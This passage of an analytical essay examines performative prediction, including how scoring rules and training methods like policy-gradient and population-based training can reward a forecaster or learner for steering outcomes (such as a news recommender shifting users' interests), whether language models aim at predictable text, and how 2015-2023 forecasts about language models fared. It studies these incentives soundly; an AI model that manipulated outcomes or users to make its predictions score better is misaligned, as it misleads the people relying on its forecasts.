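and the slope of this loss has two parts:

slope = (p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) − 0.6 × log(p / (1 − p))

The first part is zero when the forecast is accurate. The second comes from the forecaster's influence on the event. At a forecast of 0.75, the first part is zero but the second is about −0.66, so announcing a higher probability would lower the loss. The two parts cancel at about 0.95.

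| | Forecaster who refits | Forecaster who exploits her influence |
|---|---|---|
| Announced probability | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Actual chance of the event | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Average loss | 0.56 nats | 0.43 nats |

The second forecaster overstates the event's chance by 8 percentage points but has a lower loss, because her forecast has made the event more certain. Announcing the actual chance, 0.87, wouldn't improve her score, because the chance would then fall to 0.82. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss after accounting for its influence on the event.

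Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that this problem is general. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate even though an accurate one exists. When the forecast's influence on the outcome varies smoothly, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, setting aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, similarly found that these rules can reward experts for manipulating events.

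A different scoring rule helps only in limited cases. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, but these rules must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so changing the loss formula wouldn't be a general solution.

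### Which training methods reward influence

A forecaster who uses her influence over the outcome to make her forecast come true gets a lower loss, but many training methods would never lead her to do so. This depends on whether the method takes the outcome as given or counts the forecast's effect on it.

Suppose a program trains a forecasting model by announcing the model's forecast, waiting for the outcome, and taking one gradient step to reduce the loss on that outcome. The forecast affects the outcome, but the gradient treats the outcome as a fixed label, so on average it includes only the first part of the slope, which is zero at 0.75. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this method pushes the model toward accurate forecasts, although it may fail to converge.

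Policy-gradient reinforcement learning, by contrast, samples various forecasts and makes the ones that scored well more likely. Forecasts near 0.95 score better than forecasts near 0.75, partly because the forecast affects the event, so training moves the model toward 0.95.

| Training method | Where it leads in the example |
|---|---|
| Refitting the model to the latest outcomes | 0.75 |
| Gradient steps that take each outcome as given | 0.75 |
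| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning on the score | 0.95 |
| Trying many forecasts and estimating the average score of each | 0.95 |
| Searching for the learning algorithm with the best total score | Toward 0.95 |

The essay *Partial Agency* lists several names for the pattern in the first two rows, including "myopia", "stop-gradients" and "directionality". The training signal improves the system's predictions about the world, but doesn't push the system to make those predictions come true by changing the world.

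Refitting doesn't always converge. Suppose that forecasting a traffic jam with probability p makes drivers avoid the road, so that the chance of a jam becomes 1 − p. A forecaster who starts at 0.9 moves to 0.1, then back to 0.9, and so on. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges if the loss is suitably curved and the data don't change too sharply with the model. Even then, the loss can still be high. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that find stable points end at the highest loss.

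There may also be several stable forecasts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a newspaper that predicts a bank run, the prediction is accurate at probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. With their formula, repeated refitting leads to 0.1 if it starts anywhere below 0.6, and to 0.9 if it starts anywhere above. Demski's intern was right that more than one prediction could come true, but here the starting point determines which one results, without the machine preferring either.

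### Learners that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms exploit this kind of influence. They call an incentive present if a behavior would improve performance, revealed if the learner would tend to learn the behavior given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does it.

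In one test, a learner has to predict two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected squared error on the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the current step's expected squared error, but it reduces the next step's by the other number's entire variance.

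Learners trained with plain gradient descent almost never took advantage of this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave up accuracy now to make later predictions easier. The measure of performance was the same, but selection between learners revealed an incentive that had stayed hidden under gradient descent alone.

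In another test, the learner plays a game against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers its reward on the current step and raises it on the next. The team set the learner to count only immediate rewards, so it should never cooperate. Population-based training often produced cooperation anyway. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action, also did so in three of the five runs shown. The Q-learner tended to repeat its previous action, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated on the step before too. Its estimate of the value of cooperating therefore included the benefit from the earlier cooperation.

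These results support part of the case for concern, because a developer could reveal an incentive by accident. In a simulated news recommender, learners trained with population-based training also changed users' interests more than equally accurate learners trained without it, but only when they were right over 60 per cent of the time. A weak system may therefore pass a test that a more capable one would fail. All these environments were simple, though, and unlike in pretraining, the researchers had deliberately made influence useful in them.

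### Why a fixed corpus is different

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that people often confuse what trains a system with what the system seeks. In reinforcement learning, a reward changes the weights so that the computations behind a successful action become more likely. The trained system need not represent reward, or take an opportunity to get more of it. By the same reasoning, a language model can become very accurate without representing the prediction loss.

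Turner's argument shows only that the aim isn't inevitable. The fixed corpus is a stronger reason to doubt it. During pretraining, the text already exists, so the model's probabilities can't change the next token or anything after it. Perdomo and colleagues note that when the data are the same for every model, the performatively optimal model is also stable and matches the ordinary solution. The incentive to influence the text is therefore absent, rather than merely hidden in Krueger and colleagues' sense.

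For example, suppose half of the documents in a corpus start with the token A, followed by 100 more copies of it, and the other half start with B, followed by 100 random bits. A model biased toward predictable text might give A a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5. This would not make the later tokens any easier to predict during pretraining, because half of the documents would still start with B and contain 100 random bits. But it would raise the average loss on the opening token, so gradient descent would push the probability back toward 0.5.

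Pretraining penalizes steering only on the kind of text in the corpus, so a model that could detect when its output would affect what came next might steer only in use. Training would neither remove nor build that behavior. To steer, the model would need to detect those situations, work out which outputs led to predictable text, and choose them, all with capacity that could otherwise lower its loss. Drexler's argument that efficient optimization leaves out useless abilities is much stronger here than it was for route planning. It isn't a proof, because some of this ability could arise as a by-product of skills that the corpus does require, such as predicting how conversations develop.

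The corpus is also fixed only within one training run, since later web crawls pick up some model output. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the general cycle, in which a model's predictions influence its environment and the environment supplies the data for retraining. Pretraining a new model on the resulting text resembles refitting, so by itself it tends toward a model that is stable under retraining, not one that exploits its influence on the data.

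Choosing between models could add the selection that caused trouble in Krueger and colleagues' tests. If developers scored each model on web text that it had influenced and kept the design with the lowest loss, a model that had made the web more predictable would have an advantage. If they instead scored every model on the same held-out text, any influence would help all of them about equally. Krueger and colleagues used a similar remedy, called context swapping, in which they moved learners between copies of the environment so that the next learner received the benefit of a bad prediction. Context swapping nearly eliminated the behavior in most of the simple tests but didn't work well in the news simulation.

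### Preparing for later tokens

A language model may compute information at one token that helps it predict later ones. Shai's team found belief states inside transformers that contained such information. This preparation could look like an early form of a drive toward low prediction loss, since the model appears to be reducing its future loss.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for why a network's computation at one token is useful at later ones. In "pre-caching", the network computes something because it will help later, even though it is useless for the current token. In "breadcrumbs", the network computes only what helps with the current token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

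Pre-caching is possible because later positions in a transformer read the activations at earlier ones. The loss on token 50 therefore depends partly on what the network computed at token 20, so the gradient also adjusts the weights to make that earlier computation more useful for token 50. To measure the effect, the researchers removed this part of the gradient, which they call myopic training. A large difference in loss between ordinary and myopic models is a sign of pre-caching.

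They first invented a task that requires it. Each position in a sequence receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, the answer is x. If it is on, the answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. A small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, so it does better to compute one at each position and save it in case a later position needs it.

Two-layer transformers had a loss of 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training when the switch was on 30 per cent of the time. Always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26. When the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time, the losses were 0.096 and 1.10. About 90 per cent of the sines then never contribute to an answer (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but the ordinarily trained model still learned to compute them in advance.

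The evidence for pre-caching was weaker in models trained on natural language. Myopic training made little difference in models about the size of GPT-2, which fits the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching became noticeable in larger models, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia. That model is small by current standards, so present systems may pre-cache much more.

Researchers at Anthropic found a clearer case of planning in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained chatbot, the first line of a rhyming couplet that ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active, and it then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the line ended with "habit" instead. When they activated a feature for "green", the model wrote a different line that ended with "green",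 so the planned word helped to determine the words before it.

Neither result shows that a model aims at low loss. Pre-caching lets the network prepare activations that help it predict token 50, but during pretraining it can't replace token 50 with an easier one. Poets often choose a rhyme before they finish the line, so planning the rhyme of a couplet in the same way helps a model predict poetry well. That plan concerns what the text will say, and a model could plan a surprising ending as well as a predictable one. A model that planned for low loss would choose the most predictable rhyme, or write a list of identical lines instead of a poem when it could.

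### Text that repeats itself

A base model continuing a passage sometimes repeats one sentence until the program stops it. Each repetition makes the next one easier to predict, so the probabilities the model assigns to its own output rise toward 1. This looks like what a model would do if it aimed at producing predictable text.

The usual explanation has more to do with how a program chooses tokens. As *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) explains, some methods are designed to maximize the probability of the generated text, for example by always taking the most likely token. Ordinary random sampling gives less repetitive text. The user or developer chooses the method, and the model's weights are the same either way.

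Repetition is also a reasonable prediction once it has started. A web page that contains the same line three times may well be a song, a menu or a faulty file, and will often contain it a fourth time. Induction heads probably make the model predict repetition more strongly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives another repetition a probability of 0.6 after two copies of a sentence and 0.95 after three or more. A program that always picks the most likely continuation will never leave the loop. A program that samples will avoid the third copy 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise will leave the loop after about 20 more sentences on average.

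A drive for low loss should affect the probabilities themselves, so even under ordinary sampling the model should move toward repetitive text more often than similar passages in the corpus do. A repetitive loop can also begin with a simple error in the probabilities, without any preference for the predictable text that follows. No program needs to compute a loss during generation, so the model gains nothing by looping.

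### What a decisive test would measure

Researchers could test this directly by training a model on the invented corpus of A and B documents and checking that it gives each opening token a probability of 0.5. They would then change the context to indicate that the model's choice will determine the rest of the text, and see whether the model begins to favor A. The context has to change because the same context always gives the same probabilities.

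If the model gave A a probability of 0.9 and then generated the whole document, its average loss on the remaining tokens would fall from 50 bits to 10. But a preference for A could have other causes, such as a habit of choosing a common token. The researchers should therefore sometimes tell the model that B leads to the predictable text in the next document. A model that aims at low loss should then switch to B. It should also accept a higher loss on the opening token to make later tokens easier to predict, and accept a larger increase when the reduction in later loss is larger.

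The test would need a comparison model that has the tendency. Policy-gradient training could produce one by rewarding a copy of the base model for low total loss on the documents it generates. If the method detected steering in that copy but not in the base model, the negative result would be evidence that the base model lacks the tendency. If it found steering in neither, the test would be too weak to support that conclusion.

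This is harder to test with ordinary text, because nobody knows the exact probability that people would choose each continuation. A model might overuse stock phrases because it has slightly misjudged their frequency, and that could look like a preference for predictability. The researchers would have to show that the error grows when the text after the phrase is more predictable, controlling for how common the phrase is.

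The coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues is similar to part of this design. The base model typically showed no preference between the two tasks. If one continuation was more predictable than the other, a model with a strong drive to reach easier text should have favored the coin-toss result that led to it. But the team chose the tasks to reveal the chatbot's preferences, and didn't compare the coin-toss results with the predictability of the text that followed. Repeating the experiment with one formulaic task and one varied task would test more directly whether the base model aims at low prediction loss.

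## How forecasts about language modelling fared, 2015 to 2023

If predicting varied text leads a model to learn many skills, someone could in principle have forecast GPT-3's abilities. Between 2015 and 2023, researchers, bloggers and paid forecasters made many predictions about language models, and a good number have since proved right or wrong.

A forecast is worth scoring only if it is public, dated, made before the result, and specific enough to turn out wrong. Many well-known remarks are not specific enough. In February 2019, a machine-learning researcher wrote to Scott Alexander that GPT-2 was a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet. Alexander replied that people do the same thing but blend more finely (SSC Podcast, 2019). He may be right, but neither remark implies anything definite about what the next model would do.

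### Which methods would work

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) trained small recurrent networks to predict the next character of a text. A network with about 10 million parameters, trained on 474 megabytes of Linux code, produced neatly indented C with comments, and sometimes began a new file with the standard software licence. Its code also used undefined variables. Another network, trained on a geometry textbook, marked the start of a passage as a proof but its end as a lemma. Karpathy thought the start was too far back for the network to remember.

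He expected recurrent networks to become "a pervasive and critical component to intelligent systems". They did for a couple of years, and Google rebuilt its translation service around them in 2016, but transformers then displaced them. He also expected models working character by character to overtake those working word by word. That has not happened so far, since developers settled on tokens that are mostly longer than a character and shorter than a word. But he described attention as the most interesting recent innovation in network design two years before the transformer made it the central component.

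Alexander's 2019 review of Drexler's report makes the bolder claim that there was "no reason to write a single AI that both translates languages and plays Go", then or later. At the time, Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo were separate systems. Alexander was presenting Drexler's view, which also underlies the example of the translator that never plans a route, but he added that it now seemed like common sense to him. Within a year, GPT-3 combined many such skills in one model. The claim has held up better for Go, since the strongest Go programs are still specialized.

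The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) took the opposite view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He argued that larger networks of the same simple kind, trained on larger and more varied datasets, would keep gaining abilities. He thought models with trillions of parameters would be affordable and useful, and that WinoGrande, a test of common sense about pronouns, would "fall by 10t parameters". The general forecast was clearly right. The WinoGrande forecast is hard to score, because he didn't say what would count as falling and the leading laboratories stopped publishing the sizes of their models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on the test, against about 94 per cent for people.

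Gwern also extrapolated the loss, using OpenAI's formula for GPT-3:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

In the formula, C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days (10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days give a loss of 1.73, and a thousand times as much computation gives 1.24. Gwern compared the 1.73 with 3.3 for GPT-2 and concluded that the loss had halved. This seems to be a mistake, because the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 is in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats would be about 2.3, so the fall was closer to a quarter. Gwern also wrote that he didn't know which abilities the next reduction would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

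His clearest mistake was in predicting how organizations would respond to GPT-3. He thought it unlikely that many would change their approach because of it, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", and he judged that Google's laboratories lacked the vision to compete. By the end of 2022, Google, DeepMind and Meta had all trained models of GPT-3's size or larger.

### When machines would reach a given level

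The most systematic forecasts come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016. The survey covered 32 milestones, each put to a random group of at least 24 respondents. The dates below are medians, the years by which each group as a whole saw an even chance of success.

| Milestone | Median date | Outcome |
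|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | Late: robots were still much slower |
| Translate about as well as a fluent but untrained bilingual | 2024 | Roughly on time for widely written languages |
| Write readable Python for simple algorithms such as quicksort | 2024 | Early: OpenAI's Codex wrote such functions in 2021 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Early: chatbots could by 2023 |
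| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | About 25 years early |
| Routinely prove new, publishable theorems without help | about 2060 | Disputed in 2026, but far ahead of the forecast |

In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student scored 90. The last milestone requires a system to choose the theorems as well as prove them, and to meet the standard of top journals routinely. AI systems produce new proofs in 2026, but it is harder to establish whether any system meets all of those conditions.

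The researchers predicted dates that were too late for code, essays and mathematics and too early for laundry. These errors don't show that they were careless, because a forecast of an even chance by 2024 allows for success in 2021, and about half of all milestones should arrive before their median dates if the forecasts are well calibrated. The early arrivals also aren't independent evidence of poor judgment, since the same technology produced several of them. Someone who failed to foresee large language models would have been wrong about code, essays and question answering together.

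The answers also depended heavily on the wording. Respondents who were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave an even chance of this happening within 45 years. Another group was asked a logically similar question, about when every occupation would be automated, and gave an even chance within 122 years.

Three years into the survey period, school essays still looked difficult for language models. Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* reproduced GPT-2's answer to a homework question about the causes of the American Civil War. The answer first stated that the causes were easy to identify because so many books and films discuss them, then suggested that they had "something to do with race or economics or religion". GPT-2 would probably have done little better on the survey's own example of an essay question, which was about how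 whaling affected the industrial revolution.

Forecasts made close to the event weren't always accurate. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, and his students paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores by the end of June 2022 on two tests, MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Steinhardt reviewed the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

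| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The best MATH score at the time of the forecast was 6.9 per cent, so the forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points in a year. The actual gain was 43 points. They had predicted a score just above 50 per cent for 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. But they overestimated progress on making image classifiers resist deliberate tampering. As of 2026, the leading systems score close to the maximum on both tests.

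### What text would never teach

Several sceptics argued that a model trained only to predict text would not acquire certain abilities. Their reasons differed, so the same result can count against one sceptic's argument but not another's.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, attributed language models' failures to a lack of built-in structure. His 2020 essay in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, treated GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's idea that minds learn nearly everything from experience. When Marcus prompted the model with two trophies on a table and then added another, it gave a total of five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. Its completions described people from Hamburg as speaking fluent English and people from Mykonos as speaking fluent Creole. It scored 20.6 per cent on a small benchmark Marcus made.

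Some of these failures reflect the sampling method more than the model. Marcus observed that the answers varied wildly from one trial to the next, as happens under random sampling when a model spreads its probability over several answers. His criticism still holds, because a model that could reliably work out the total would have put nearly all its probability on three. He concluded that the experiment had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. He only implied a forecast, since he set no date and didn't say that a larger model must fail. GPT-3, a much larger model, came out later that year.

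In August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a new set of failures, by GPT-3, in *MIT Technology Review*. In one, GPT-3 continued a story about a person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice by having the person drink it and die. When Alexander tried both sets of prompts on newer versions in 2022, most of the failures had disappeared. Scale had fixed most of these particular mistakes, though Marcus could reply that each new model made new ones.

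He also correctly predicted in December 2022, three months before GPT-4's release, that the model would still make foolish errors and state falsehoods with confidence, and that it wouldn't be a general intelligence. OpenAI warned in its GPT-4 report that the model was not fully reliable and still invented facts.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn what language means. They prompted GPT-2 with a plea for help from somebody chased by a bear and armed only with sticks, and separately with the start of a sum, "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 failed at both, and they argued that the sum was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, also a pure language model, got every two-digit addition right when its prompt contained examples. Responses to the bear prompt are harder to score because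 nobody specified what would count as good advice, but current chatbots give sensible answers to such questions.

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought text lacked some of the information models needed. In a January 2022 interview, he said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too, but that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Before the end of the year, chatbots based on GPT-3.5 could correctly say what happens to the object. They had been trained on text and code, mostly written before the interview, so they probably didn't learn the answer from discussions of his example.

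LeCun wrongly assumed that a model can learn a fact only if text states it. People rarely write that an object on a table moves when the table does, but they often write about spilled drinks, loaded trolleys and trays carried up stairs, and a model that has learned the pattern they share will predict all of them better. Marcus had never accepted missing information as an excuse. In a footnote, he called it absurd to say that a text-only system couldn't be expected to understand, and pointed to the six-word story about unworn baby shoes, which readers understand without a picture.

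### Where optimists overshot

Much of the confident talk prompted by GPT-4's release in March 2023 was not forecasting. For example, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Microsoft researchers, described a system they had already tried.

Some specific forecasts were wrong. In March 2023 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen wrote that he had heard OpenAI would finish training GPT-5 by December and that the company expected it to achieve artificial general intelligence. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and did not claim that it had done so. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted that hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, would be "largely eliminated by 2025". They became less common, but at the end of 2025 judges were still penalizing lawyers for citing cases that chatbots had made up.

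The next table sets the main forecasts from outside the surveys side by side.

| Forecast | Date | Test it implies | Outcome at the time | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy: recurrent networks will be pervasive | 2015 | Do leading systems use them? | Yes, for a few years | Miss: transformers dominate |
| *Book Review*: no reason for one AI to translate and play Go | 2019 | Do developers combine such skills? | GPT-3 combined many | Miss, except for expert Go |
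| Marcus: text predictors won't overcome GPT-2's failures (implied) | 2020 | His prompts, on larger models | GPT-3 fixed many | Miss on the prompts |
| Bender and Koller: simple sums are beyond any pure language model | 2020 | "Three plus five equals" | GPT-3 could add | Miss |
| Gwern: scaling will keep bringing abilities | 2020 | Are much larger models much abler? | Yes, by 2023 | Hit |
| Gwern: an arms race is unlikely | 2020 | Do rivals build similar models? | Yes, by 2022 | Miss |
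| LeCun: text can't teach that objects move with tables | 2022 | Ask a text-trained model | Correct within a year | Miss on the example |
| Marcus: GPT-4 will be unreliable | 2022 | Does it still invent facts? | Yes | Hit |
| Suleyman: hallucinations largely gone by 2025 | 2023 | Do they persist? | Yes | Miss |

### Behaviour and understanding

Most of the sceptics also claimed that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, which no prompt can test directly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told *The New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that prediction is only one component of comprehension. He wrote that Shakespeare's audience probably didn't expect the poet to compare someone to a summer's day, but still knew what he meant.

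The example is weaker than it looks because a good predictor can fail to predict a word, as long as it then predicts well what follows. An audience that understood the comparison could do the same.

Gwern roughly agreed with Sutskever. If a model predicted every string as well as a person could, including the next line of a mathematics lesson, he couldn't see what it would still misunderstand. But he had never found the argument convincing as a forecast, and he compared it to a magic trick because it didn't show that any affordable model would predict that well.

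Someone can consistently hold that a system behaves perfectly and understands nothing, but then its failures don't prove anything about its understanding either. Marcus used GPT-2's failures with the trophies and cookies as evidence that it had no idea what it was talking about, and critics who argue this way have to give some weight to later models' correct answers. Similarly, Bender and Koller can keep their argument about form and meaning despite GPT-3's arithmetic, but only if they give up their prediction about the sum, which made the argument easy to test.

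All of them still hold the general view. Marcus continues to argue that language models are unreliable and need to work alongside explicit symbolic reasoning. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, meant to learn how physical things behave from data such as video. Bender published *The AI Con* with the sociologist Alex Hanna in 2025, and still denies that these systems understand language. LeCun predicts what the next generation of systems will need, so events may show whether he is right, but it is much harder to imagine a result that would settle Bender's claim.

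### Which successes belong to prediction

Many of the later successes came from post-trained systems, some of which could also run programs or search the web, so these successes are weaker evidence of what next-token prediction can do alone. The chatbots that answered LeCun's question had learned from human feedback as well as text. DeepSeek's Putnam result depended on extensive reinforcement learning and on checking many attempts.

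This problem does not affect GPT-3's arithmetic results or the scores that surprised Steinhardt's forecasters. The MMLU result came from the base model Chinchilla. The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, a language model given further next-token training on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics. Minerva reached 50.3 per cent by writing many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. With a single solution it scored 33.6 per cent, still far above the forecast of 12.7 per cent.

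A base model from before 2022 would be a cleaner test of LeCun's claim than a chatbot trained with human feedback. That feedback is also text, though, and it is unlikely to have included much about objects on tables. Post-training probably helped the model give direct, orderly answers, and its knowledge of physics probably came from pretraining.

### How foreseeable it was

Gwern asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear when they did, and answered "Not that I know of". He said he had expected the improvement to be tailing off by about 100 billion parameters. Elsewhere in the essay, though, he called the development easy to predict for anyone who had listened to the right people, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1998, Moravec expected affordable computers to rival the human brain in the 2020s.

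Both statements can be true, but the second depends on hindsight, because a reader who now picks out the few people who were right will always find that somebody knew. In 2010 nobody could reliably tell that Moravec was one of the right people. Enthusiasts had predicted intelligent machines for decades, and Gwern himself had dismissed the advocates of scaling when he first took an interest in AI.

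The same selection works against sceptics. The examples of LeCun's table and the bear became famous because models later handled them, whereas few people repeat the dull but correct forecast that GPT-4 would still make things up. Later edits can also obscure what was originally predicted. *The Scaling Hypothesis* asked whether GPT-3 would start a race to build huge models trained on text, video and thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and it now includes a note from October 2025 that reads "Roughly, yes". That note is clearly dated, but many web pages change without any such mark.

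People also misremember, or never knew, what their colleagues believed. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 language researchers in 2022. Only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field, given the resources that might exist this century. Respondents had guessed that 47 per cent would agree, nearly three times the actual share. They were evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, with 51 per cent saying it could.

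Surveys suffer less from selection because the researchers choose the questions and record the answers before anyone knows the results. Only 21 per cent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part in the 2016 survey, but the participants differed little from the rest in seniority or country of origin. The survey's largest gap is that none of its 32 milestones covered whether one system would translate, write essays and write code. It treated these as separate achievements, each with its own date, so a respondent could have got every date right without expecting a general system.
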